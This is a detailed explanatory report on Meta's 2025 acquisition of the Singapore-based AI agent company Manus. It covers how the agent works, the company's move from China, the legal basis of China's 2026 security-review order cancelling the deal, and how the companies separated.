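# Meta's purchase of the AI agent company Manus and China's order to reverse it

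## What did Meta buy, and how had Manus left China?

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it was buying Manus. The press put the price at $2 billion or more. China's Ministry of Commerce announced an inquiry in January 2026. On 27 April an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it. By early September Manus was running independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

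The April order gave no reasons, so accounts of the case combine a few official statements with lawyers' inferences and press reports, often based on unnamed sources. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, is useful because it separates confirmed facts from reported ones. By its account, less is confirmed on several points about Manus's early history than the headlines suggest.

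### How Manus works

Shortly after Meta released its Llama 4 language models, a tester at the United Nations University (UNU) asked Manus for a critical analysis of them, covering concerns about Meta's approach to openness, whether the published test results were trustworthy, and how to get access to the models. According to UNU's *Beyond Chatbots*, Manus opened its own browser session, searched research papers, developer forums and news articles, and displayed a to-do list that it updated as it worked. It finished the report within about fifteen minutes, while the tester was away getting coffee. Manus added citations only when asked, and working links only after a second request. The report leaned towards criticism and relied on Reddit posts about manipulated benchmarks, whose credibility Manus had not checked.

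Manus runs a language model in a loop, which its co-founder and chief scientist Yichao Ji described in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025). The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then picks one action, such as opening a web page. Manus carries out that action in a sandbox, a virtual computer separate from the user's own, and adds the action and its result to the text the model reads. The model then picks the next action, and so on until the task is done. A typical task takes around 50 actions. The model reads about 100 tokens (fragments of words) for every one it writes.

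Loops of that length tend to go wrong, and much of Manus's own engineering is meant to prevent that. A model can lose track of its goal in a long text, so Manus has it keep rewriting the to-do list at the end, where it is less likely to overlook the plan. Web pages fill up the space, so Manus drops their contents but keeps their addresses, and the model can fetch a page again if needed. Manus leaves failed actions in the text because Ji found that this makes the model less likely to repeat them. Manus also avoids changing anything near the start of the text so that it can reuse what the model has already processed. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, reused text cost $0.30 per million tokens, against $3 for new text.

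Manus's language models came from other companies. It launched on Claude Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, together with open-source tools, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that it also used models from the Chinese company Alibaba and gave some models extra training. The team chose to build on other companies' models because Ji had trained models from scratch at an earlier startup and GPT-3 had made them irrelevant, and because this approach let the team ship improvements in hours instead of weeks.

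So Meta was buying a way of directing models and tools, along with the team that developed it and the customers who paid for it. In a post quoted by Sun (2025), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called the team world class at exploring the "capability overhang of today's models", meaning abilities the models already have but that ordinary use does not bring out. But the research firm Trivium China wrote in *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?* that Manus arguably had no core intellectual property that China would fear losing. Ji had already published a good part of the method five months before the sale.

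### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that gave users access to several companies' language models. The company aimed Monica at foreign markets from the start, and by 2024 the product had more than ten million users and was profitable, according to The Decoder. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly offered $30 million for the team early that year, a figure TechNode took from the Chinese outlet LatePost.

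The corporate structure extended abroad well before Manus existed as a product, with Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. established in Singapore in August 2023. Zhang (2025), in *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*, reported that a Cayman Islands parent owned all of the Singapore company and that a Hong Kong company held a second Beijing affiliate. The Chambers analysis could not verify the Cayman company's exact name and makes no finding on it. For the Beijing company, it relies on the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the company's engineers built the early version of Manus and that Xiao still held 28% of the company in early 2025.

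Manus launched on 6 March 2025, by invitation only. A demonstration video spread quickly, and Fortune (2025) described a scramble for invitations. It also reported comparisons with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled Silicon Valley that January. People sold invitation codes for more than 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

In April Bloomberg reported that Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, had led a $75 million round valuing Manus at about $500 million. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025), that was five times its valuation after an earlier round of about $10 million from two Chinese investors, Tencent and HSG. The company has confirmed the $75 million and a board seat for a Benchmark partner, but not the valuation. Manus wrote in December 2025 that it raised the money before its launch,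 but *Chinese Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Seeks $500 Million Valuation*, by Mascarenhas, Osawa and Yang, reported that it was still talking to investors after the March release. One possible explanation is that the company counts its launch from April, since the December post puts the launch eight months earlier.

The founders then reportedly left for Singapore in May, and in June the head of product publicly confirmed that the headquarters had moved. In early July Zhang reported that more than 40 core technical staff had transferred and that the company was laying off many of the others in China, where it had about 120 employees. The company cleared its Chinese social media accounts and dropped a planned collaboration with Alibaba's Qwen models, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025). It also blocked users with Chinese internet addresses,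 according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026).

The extent of the exit is less certain. The Internet Governance Project wrote that Manus closed its Beijing and Wuhan offices. Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* said that Manus closed "most" operations and cited a Singapore newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, for the claim that Butterfly Effect itself remained in China. As late as 30 December, Semafor's *Meta to buy startup Manus* (2025) reported that the parent company had offices in Beijing. Meta's promise that week to end Manus's operations in China also suggests that some remained.

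### The American rules and the reasons for leaving

The Benchmark round came just after new US outbound investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The rules ban some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum technology, and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. They also cover Hong Kong and Macau, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* (2024) explains. Lawyers often call them "reverse CFIUS", after the committee that reviews foreign investments in American businesses. But investors could not submit a deal for clearance or ask for an advisory opinion, Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) warned. They had to decide for themselves whether the rules applied, and they bore the risk of being wrong.

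Benchmark decided that the rules did not cover its investment in Manus. According to Semafor, several law firms had advised it that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on existing models, and so was not developing AI as the rules defined it. The lawyers also concluded that Manus was not technically a Chinese company, because its parent was in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in four countries, and its data was stored on Western companies' servers outside China. After other technology investors publicly criticised the deal, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rules covered the investment and, if not, why not. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, also criticised the deal, asking on X who thought it was a good idea for Americans to "subsidize our biggest adversary in AI".

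The wrapper argument had some force, given how Manus worked, though Semafor pointed out that Ji had claimed "emergent capabilities" for the agent and that much recent progress in AI had come from running existing models in cleverer ways. The nationality argument was weaker in May 2025, when Manus still had well over a hundred people in China, but moving them would strengthen it. The later accounts mention no penalty or formal finding against Benchmark. Trivium China wrote that the scrutiny seemed to fade once the relocation was complete, and Wall Street Journal sources cited by The Decoder said the move helped reassure American regulators.

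Asked about the layoffs, the company said that it was restructuring to improve efficiency (Xu, 2025, *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*). A source close to the company told Zhang that Manus could not get Nvidia's most advanced chips, which had slowed development. Lack of chips is a doubtful motive for leaving China because Manus had chosen not to train its own large models, although running agents for many users also takes computing power. Access to American models is a more convincing motive. Investors believed that Manus had to leave to keep working with OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the product has little to offer without a strong model.

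Manus could also expect to earn more from customers abroad. Xiao said in a podcast that foreign users might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users, and he multiplied that by an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar to get a market 35 times bigger. That figure is generous, since it works only if "five times" ignores the currency, as in 50 dollars against 10 yuan, but on either reading foreign users would pay more. Trivium China considers weak demand at home the fundamental reason for leaving. Cui Fan, a Beijing professor who advises the commerce ministry, wrote that American investment restrictions had "undoubtedly" driven Manus to shed its Chinese connections step by step.

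Both explanations can be true of different decisions. Demand explains why the team sold abroad, which it had done from Beijing since the days of Monica. It does not explain why the engineers had to leave, or why the company turned down investment from Chinese local governments, which the founders reportedly feared would draw scrutiny in the West. American regulation better explains those choices, and the timing fits, since the founders moved in the same month the Treasury's questions became public.

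### The sale

Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. It would keep selling subscriptions through its app and website and stay in Singapore. Meta planned to build the agent into its consumer and business products, including the Meta AI assistant. Xiao was to become a vice president at Meta, reporting to the chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, rather than to Wang's research laboratory, which suggests that Meta wanted a product more than a research project.

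Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported that the talks lasted about ten days, citing people familiar with the matter, and LatePost reported the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly wanted to finish before the new year.

Meta moved quickly to calm worries about China. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*, reported that a Meta spokesperson had told Nikkei Asia there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the transaction and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, another early Chinese backer, would therefore have to give up any stakes they still held. The statement was made to the press and, as far as the public record shows, was not a formal undertaking to the US government, but it was clearly aimed at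 politicians and regulators in Washington.

Neither company disclosed a price. Bloomberg's sources said it was more than $2 billion. The Wall Street Journal later reported $2.5 billion plus a $500 million pool to retain employees, and some headlines used the combined $3 billion. Split evenly among roughly 100 employees, the pool would come to about $5 million each. According to TechNode, Manus had been negotiating a funding round at a $2 billion valuation before Meta stepped in, which is close to Bloomberg's figure.

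Meta paid $2 billion to $2.5 billion, four to five times the valuation reported in April. On 17 December, Manus had announced that its annual recurring revenue, meaning current subscriptions projected over a full year, had passed $100 million. The price was 20 to 25 times that figure. Manus put its annual rate at more than $125 million when it included usage fees and other income, which lowers the multiple to between 16 and 20.

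Sources disagree on when the deal closed. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta acquires Manus to strengthen push to AI agents* (2025) reported that it closed on Monday, 29 December, and MergerLinks (2025), a database of corporate deals, lists it as completed. Bloomberg wrote only that Meta had "agreed to buy" the company. The Decoder, relaying a Meta spokesperson's assurance about Chinese stakes, wrote that the deal had yet to close, and *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* described it as pending government approval. TechNode still called it a "proposed acquisition" in September 2026.

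The best evidence of when Meta took ownership of Manus came when the two companies separated. In August 2026 Manus told its users that it would delete some of their data created on or after 29 December, the date Meta acquired the startup, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The simplest reading is that Meta owned Manus from that day, about ten days after serious talks began and before any Chinese authority had commented publicly on the sale. But the deal was also announced that day, so a cautious lawyer might have chosen it as a safe cut-off regardless of when the sale legally closed.

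## On what grounds did China stop a sale between an American and a Singaporean company?

China stopped the sale through its security review, a procedure for examining foreign investments that may affect national security. China did not explain in its order how buying a Singaporean company amounted to investing in China, or what danger the purchase posed. Lawyers and state media have since tried to explain both.

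### From a trade inquiry to a prohibition

China first commented officially on 8 January 2026, ten days after Meta announced the purchase. The Financial Times had reported that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was assessing whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. Asked about such reports, the ministry's spokesman said that companies must follow Chinese law when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data abroad or carry out cross-border mergers, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. He said the ministry would work with other departments to check whether the acquisition complied with laws on export control, technology import and export, and outbound investment. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) gives the same two lists.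 The Chambers analysis combines the lists, but the spokesman mentioned data transfer and mergers only in the general reminder about Chinese law.

Neither list included the security review that later stopped the deal. Two weeks after the statement, the German research institute MERICS wrote in *China Essentials* (2026) that the Chinese authorities were "scrambling to find a hook". Its analyst thought they had limited options if Manus had followed the rules on outbound investment. Geopolitechs thought China might not penalise Manus at all.

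The Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing in March and then told them they could not leave China (relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported only that officials had advised two executives not to leave for the time being, which Chambers reads as guidance and not a formal exit ban. In May staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, wrote without qualification in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Beijing "has barred" Xiao from leaving.

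Chinese officials neither confirmed nor denied any of this. "I'm not familiar with that," a foreign ministry spokesman told Agence France-Presse, referring the reporter to the competent authorities, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026* (2026). Chambers attributes a similar reply to MOFCOM on 2 April, but the short English summary in Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) has only general remarks about lawful business abroad. Officials probably did tell the founders to stay, since two newspapers reported it. The evidence for a formal ban is weaker, though most people would follow travel advice from officials investigating their company.

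The questions at the March meeting concerned possible breaches of foreign investment rules "related to its onshore Chinese entities", according to the extract in OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*. If that is right, the inquiry had already shifted from the trade laws MOFCOM listed in January towards the rules the NDRC used in April.

The security review office issued its one-sentence order on 27 April. In Xinhua's English version, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office prohibits foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. The order did not name Meta, give a reason or set a public deadline. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The next day,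 the foreign ministry again referred reporters to the competent authorities, according to Zhao's *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case* (2026).

### The export rules that analysts expected China to use

In January Trivium China predicted that Beijing would use its technology export controls, which require companies to get approval before they transfer listed technologies abroad. The underlying regulations, the Chinese State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), cover transfers out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and include trade secrets and technical services as well as patents. A Beijing company that passed its know-how to a sister company in Singapore could therefore have exported technology without selling anything to an outsider.

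This route would have spared China from claiming authority over a sale between two foreign companies. Cui Fan, the professor who advises MOFCOM, made that argument five days before the ministry's statement. Cui wrote that regulators should ask which technologies Manus's people and companies in China had sent abroad, when and how, and not what its Singapore or Cayman companies were passing to Americans. If restricted technology had left China without permission, those responsible could face criminal charges.

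But the government would have had to find a listed technology that Manus had exported. The most commonly cited entry in China's export catalogue is item 96, which covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces. Chambers notes that it covers only technologies designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's ethnic minorities. Manus fits that description poorly because it was built for foreign users on other companies' models. Chambers does not rule the entry out, but concludes that there is not enough public information to show that it applied.

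No Chinese authority has publicly found that Manus broke the export rules. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, still lists export control among the likely concerns behind the April order. But Zhou claims only that Manus needed approval to the extent that its technology fell into a restricted category.

China's use of a security review surprised many lawyers and policy watchers, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. But the review had clear advantages for the government over an export case, which requires an unapproved transfer of a listed technology and penalizes the exporter. Under a security review, the government can cancel a purchase after deciding only that the investment affects national security.

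### How the security review works

The NDRC and MOFCOM issued the review rules in December 2020, and they took effect the following month. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations database, carries an English text. The rules apply to investment by foreigners "directly or indirectly" within Chinese territory. The most disputed part of the case is whether Meta's purchase met that condition.

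Investors must file before they invest if the deal falls into either of two categories. The first is defence and sites near military facilities, where a stake of any size counts. The second is a long list of civilian sectors, including "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies", where they must file only if the foreign investor gains actual control. The rules do not define "important" or "key", so the review office decides what qualifies. Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer who works on security reviews, thinks a general-purpose AI agent obviously does, though others could reasonably disagree about Manus because it ran on other companies' models.

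Control is the easiest test to apply, because Meta bought the whole company and so clearly had control. A foreign investor has control if it holds more than 50% of the shares, if it holds a smaller stake whose votes can significantly affect board or shareholder decisions, or if it has any other significant influence over the company's business, staff, finances or technology.

On that reading, Meta and Manus should have filed before the sale. They did not, according to a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state television, summarised in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. When parties fail to file, the office must order them to do so, and if they refuse it can make them dispose of the shares or assets. The April order instead used the language of a prohibition, which the rules provide for investments that parties have reported. The companies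 may have filed late, or the office may have proceeded as if they had, but the order does not make clear which.

After a filing, the office has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary. A general review then takes up to 30 working days. If a security concern remains, a special review takes up to 60 more, and the office can extend it. Time that the parties spend supplying extra material does not count, and a revised investment plan restarts the review period.

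These stages add up to 105 working days. The order came on 27 April, 109 calendar days after MOFCOM's statement on 8 January, but that period included only 77 weekdays before subtracting public holidays. If the formal review began on or after 8 January, the office must have finished at least one stage early. But MOFCOM's statement announced an inquiry under other laws, and nobody has published the date the security review began, so the 109 days cannot be matched to the stages.

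A special review can end in clearance, clearance with conditions that the parties accept in writing, or prohibition. Chambers infers that a prohibition usually follows failed talks, because the rules let parties consult the office, answer its questions and change their plans during the review. A researcher at a MOFCOM institute told state television that regulators had consulted the parties concerned. Geopolitechs gives keeping data in China and separating operations as typical conditions, but neither would have achieved much with a company whose data and staff were already abroad.

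Normally the parties must not carry out the investment during the review. This review came after Meta had completed the purchase in late December, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026). In such cases the rules require the parties to dispose of the shares or assets within a set time and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

Meta and Manus could not appeal because Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. The parties cannot ask for administrative reconsideration or sue, so no Chinese court will rule on whether the office had authority over the sale.

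### Did China have jurisdiction over the sale?

The rules list buying the shares or assets of "a domestic enterprise" as an example of foreign investment, but Meta bought a company registered and headquartered in Singapore. According to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, Beijing might get around this by arguing that Manus still had a presence in China or that the technology should never have left the country.

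The argument from a remaining presence in China fits the text better. Peng, Shen and Sun (2026) write in *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition* that Beijing Red Butterfly Technology launched Manus. Its founder and investors held it through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, and it had a subsidiary in Wuhan. Red Butterfly is probably the second Beijing affiliate that Zhang described in 2025. If Meta bought the company at the top of that chain, it also acquired the Chinese companies below it, which is the most natural meaning of "indirectly". But the order did not identify the companies it covered. Peng and colleagues also write that the Chinese companies kept only non-core operations after the move, so this argument gives China a claim over those operations but only a weak reason to cancel the whole purchase.

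Peng and colleagues therefore argue more broadly that the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta were parts of one arrangement that transferred a Chinese business to a foreign buyer. Chambers reconstructs the government's reasoning in much the same way. Engineers began the work in China, which connects it to China. The product, technology and team stayed largely the same when the company moved, so Manus remained one continuous project. The sale then put that project under an American company's control, which triggered the review.

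Chambers finds support for this in the order's use of the word "project". It translates the order as prohibiting the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project", which could mean that the office was looking at more than the shares of one Singaporean company. The word is weak evidence, because in Xinhua's English version "project" describes the acquisition, not Manus, and may just be an official term for a deal.

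The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the move and the sale were a single arrangement. Manus moved months before its talks with Meta began, and it was negotiating a funding round, not a sale, when Meta stepped in. The public record does not show that the founders moved in order to sell, though they may have hoped for an American buyer all along. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on the combined effect of the steps rather than on a plan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission goes further and writes that the NDRC treated the relocation as designed to get around Chinese oversight, although the published order contains no such finding.

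It is also unclear how strong a company's connection to China must be. Zhou writes that regulators look at where a company developed its core technology, how closely its key staff remain tied to China, and how much of its data, research and business is there. Zhou describes this as judging substance over form, as do Peng and colleagues, and both say it is normal in security reviews. But the Chinese rules contain no such test and give no thresholds. Trivium China says Beijing had never publicly used the mechanism before, so there is little past practice to consult.

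The broad argument explains the order better than the narrow one because it covers everything that made Manus valuable, but it also depends more on official discretion. Chambers calls its version a plausible reconstruction and acknowledges that the decision did not specify the legal link between Manus's Chinese origins and foreign investment review.

### The nearest thing to official reasons

The account Yuyuan Tantian gave the fullest explanation from the Chinese side. It is not a government body, and nothing it publishes has legal force. But state television and the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, had published similar commentaries on the day of the order, and Geopolitechs thinks that together they reflect the government's view. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* restated the order more plainly than the original, as a ban on Meta's acquisition of Manus.

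The account objected to the sequence in which Manus had developed its product with Chinese resources, recast itself as a Singaporean company under American pressure, and then tried to sell itself to a foreign buyer. The red line was actual control. The commentary argued that the security review suited the case because it covers a whole transaction, while export and data rules cover only parts of it. The review also lets officials look past a Singaporean company to the technology, people and data behind it. The commentary insisted that Chinese AI companies could still raise money and expand abroad. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* reports that the NDRC's spokesman later also denied that the agency had ever required Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment.

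Yuyuan Tantian relied heavily on Shen, who also co-wrote the Peng article, so the two accounts are not independent. Shen named three risks to consider in such a deal: that foreigners would control critical algorithms and models, that a research team which had worked mainly in China would take its abilities abroad, and that the training or user data included sensitive information from China.

Of these risks, the technological one looks small in Manus's case, because the company used other companies' models and Ji had published an account of its method. The data risk is hard to judge, because little is known about the data Manus used for extra training. The talent risk is better supported, since the sale would have brought the engineers who had moved from China into Meta.

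In the state television interview, Zhou Mi, the researcher at the MOFCOM institute, also said that many people believed Manus had arranged its move to avoid regulation, and that more companies might do the same if the authorities left such practices unchecked. Trivium China had suggested the same motive in January.

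## How was a completed deal undone?

Meta and Manus separated in stages over the summer of 2026. Meta cut the links between their computer systems in June, Manus deleted some users' data in August, and on 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again. The announcement came 127 days after the April order, slightly longer than the 119 days Meta had owned Manus before the order. Manus published dates and instructions for its users but no financial terms, so most information about the money comes from press reports.

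### What had to be reversed

China had never before ordered companies to undo a completed deal under its security review rules, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). So there was no precedent for what restoring the earlier situation meant in practice. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expected that Meta would have to end the purchase agreement, give up all control of Manus, get its $2 billion back, and destroy the data, technology and documents it had acquired.

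The refund was awkward because Meta had paid Manus's shareholders, not Manus itself. The founders and investors would each have had to return what they had received, and venture capital funds often pass such proceeds on to their own investors.

Undoing the deal also meant separating the Manus team from Meta. The research firm Sacra counted 105 Manus employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco in December 2025. Both O'Melveny and the Commission's staff wrote in early May that Meta had already begun integrating Manus, and the Commission's staff expected the separation to be complex, costly and slow.

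But Manus had kept its own app and subscribers, and it went on releasing products under Meta. In January it launched a tool for building mobile apps. In February it put its agents on Telegram, a rival to Meta's WhatsApp, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Because Manus still had its own product and customers, it was much easier to detach than if Meta had fully absorbed it.

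### Why Meta complied

According to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful but did not contest the order. This conceded little, since Chinese law allows no appeal against a security review decision. Meta could still have ignored the order, because it is an American company and China already blocks its platforms.

Meta still had a lot to lose in China. Chinese companies buy advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers abroad, and the Commission's staff put Meta's sales to them at $18 billion in 2024. At that rate, if Beijing told those companies to advertise elsewhere, Meta would lose revenue equal to the price of Manus in about six weeks, though Chinese exporters would also be hurt. The staff wrote only that Beijing "may have some leverage" and did not report any threats by officials against Meta's advertising business.

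They also wrote that if Meta refused to comply, the NDRC could impose penalties and criminal charges were possible. China could put pressure on the sellers more easily than on Meta. Officials had reportedly told Xiao and Ji not to leave the country, so Meta had bought a team whose two leaders might not be able to join it abroad. Three of Manus's investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, depend on China for much of their business, so they had good reason to cooperate. With the founders and these investors under pressure, Meta would have struggled to get much value from Manus even if it had refused to give the company up.

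### Separating the systems

The first reported step came about five weeks after the order. Since the start of June, Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. Meta told employees in an internal memo to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems and not to start new ones.

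The memo described this as "sunsetting" Manus, but the instructions concerned Meta's internal use, and outside customers could still use the product. Meta also had its own consumer agent, Muse, which was in wide use by October.

*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported on 12 June that Meta had "fully severed" operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. The companies' computer systems may have been separated by then, but two months later Manus was still saying it would return to independence "soon".

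### The buyback and the undisclosed repayment

Stan also reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. Eight days later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report from the technology news site The Information that the original investors planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, with HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent taking part. Both figures could be right if the founders wanted outside money for half the price and the earlier shareholders were to cover the rest from what Meta had paid them, but that is a guess.

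The April order required the parties to cancel the deal, which is not quite the same as a buyback. The result for Meta is similar if the price is the same, but it can be very different for the sellers. Every seller returns the money they received in a cancellation, whereas a seller who stays out of a buyback can keep it while others pay Meta.

This matters most for Benchmark, the American firm that led the $75 million round in 2025. If the reported $500 million valuation was right, that round bought up to 15% of Manus, a stake that would have been worth about $300 million when Meta bought the company. Benchmark is not among the investors named in June or in a later funding round. No one has disclosed whether Benchmark returned its proceeds, kept them or still has a stake.

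Benchmark had reason to stay away because, according to The Business Times, Manus was now considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. If it did, Benchmark could no longer argue that Manus was not a Chinese company under US investment rules.

How much Meta got back is also undisclosed. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to American regulators for the first quarter, covers a period before the order and so cannot show a repayment. It shows that Meta spent only $372 million in cash on acquisitions between January and March, and still owed $2,169 million for businesses and intangible assets at the end of March. If the reported price of Manus is right, Meta either paid most of it in the last days of December or still owed most of it three months later.

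If Meta still owed most of the price, undoing the deal would have been far simpler, because the parties could have cancelled the debt instead of collecting refunds. Meta's cash flow statement shows an unpaid amount close to the reported price of Manus, but does not link it to a specific company, and it may have been for other purchases.

### Deleting the users' data

Manus announced on 11 August, in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), that as part of the separation it would delete data that "certain users" had generated on or after 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. Those users could back up their data until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August. They would then lose access to their accounts for two days while Manus deleted the data, and could restore their backups from 25 August. Manus did not charge them during the backup period.

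Some press reports got the dates wrong. Stanciuc gave the deadline as 24 August, after the backup tool was due to close. China Daily reported in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) that users could make backups on 23 August, but the tool was available for only the first eight hours of that day.

Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" but did not name the jurisdictions or the rules. It also had not disclosed how many users were affected, according to Stanciuc. The Chinese order does not easily explain why the deletion was limited to some users. If China had demanded the removal of everything from the Meta period, Manus would presumably have deleted it for everyone. Protecting the data of users in China is also an unlikely reason, because Manus had blocked Chinese internet addresses in 2025.

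Privacy or data-transfer laws that depend on where a user lives would explain the pattern better, and would explain why Manus let people put the same data back two days later. Such laws can treat a company passing personal data to a new owner differently from users handing it over themselves. Manus has not confirmed this explanation.

### Manus after Meta

On 1 September Manus announced that it had "formally resumed independent operations" and that its founding team would continue to lead it. Users who had not yet restored their backups could do so without a deadline.

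Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms that focus on China, led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The report does not give a valuation. It is unclear whether the money helped pay for the buyback or was all for running the business.

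Meta promised in December 2025 that no Chinese ownership of Manus would remain. The result is close to the opposite, as all five investors named in October are Chinese or specialise in China.

The buyers have also backed a much larger business than Meta did. AsiaOne cites a June report by The Information that Manus's annualised revenue had reached about $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought it. If that figure and the reported $2 billion buyback price are right, the buyers paid about four times annual revenue, while Meta had paid at least 20 times. Meta would have recovered its money but gained nothing from the company's growth.

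Manus probably still works mainly from Singapore. Most of its employees were there when Meta bought it, according to Fortune (2025), and neither of its announcements about the separation mentions a move. Manus stores its data in the United States and Singapore, according to the August notice. It is not publicly known whether the company went ahead with the joint venture in China. AsiaOne writes that this structure would prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong, but a source familiar with the matter said Manus would not begin the listing process until 2027 at the earliest.

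### What could not be restored

Meta could give up control and shut off access to its systems, and Manus was running its own service again within about four months of the order. The founders are in charge of Manus, but neither company has disclosed whether any other employees stayed with Meta or what happened to the reported $500 million pool meant to retain them.

Manus's August notice covers data that its users generated. It does not mention any code, documents or customer information that Meta may have copied while it owned the company. The Commission's staff thought Meta would have to destroy such material, but there is no public confirmation that it did. Outsiders would find that hard to check, since a company that deletes files may be unable to prove that no copies remain.

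Know-how is even harder to return, because engineers cannot unlearn it. Meta's engineers had about five months before the June cutoff to learn how Manus directed its models and tools. Ji had already published much of the method, but the unpublished material was probably more valuable. It included the code and the record of which tasks the agent failed at for paying customers. There is no public evidence of how much of the unpublished material Meta's engineers saw.

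The Commission's staff suggested that Manus's core team might in turn have absorbed valuable technical knowledge from Meta during the integration. Manus's staff reportedly had access to Meta's internal data systems until June, about five weeks after China ordered the companies to separate. Chinese commentators defended the review as a way to keep technology and talent from going abroad, but it may also have sent some American know-how to a company that now has mostly Chinese backers. How much depends on what the team worked on at Meta, which neither company has described.

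## What has the case changed for AI deals between the United States and China?

Since the spring of 2026, Chinese officials have reportedly told leading AI companies to get approval before taking American capital. A regulation in force since 1 July also lets China review both a company's move abroad and its later sale. The US Treasury has proposed banning investment in any Chinese company that develops AI. Both governments were working on their rules before Meta bought Manus, so the case did not start all of these changes.

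### The warnings to other companies

Three days before the April order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. According to its unnamed sources, these included two language model developers, Moonshot AI in Beijing and StepFun in Shanghai. Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. Regulators also did not want ByteDance to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. It is unclear whether they had told the company this, since Reuters corrected its summary of the story to say that regulators had "decided on" the restrictions, not "told" ByteDance about them.

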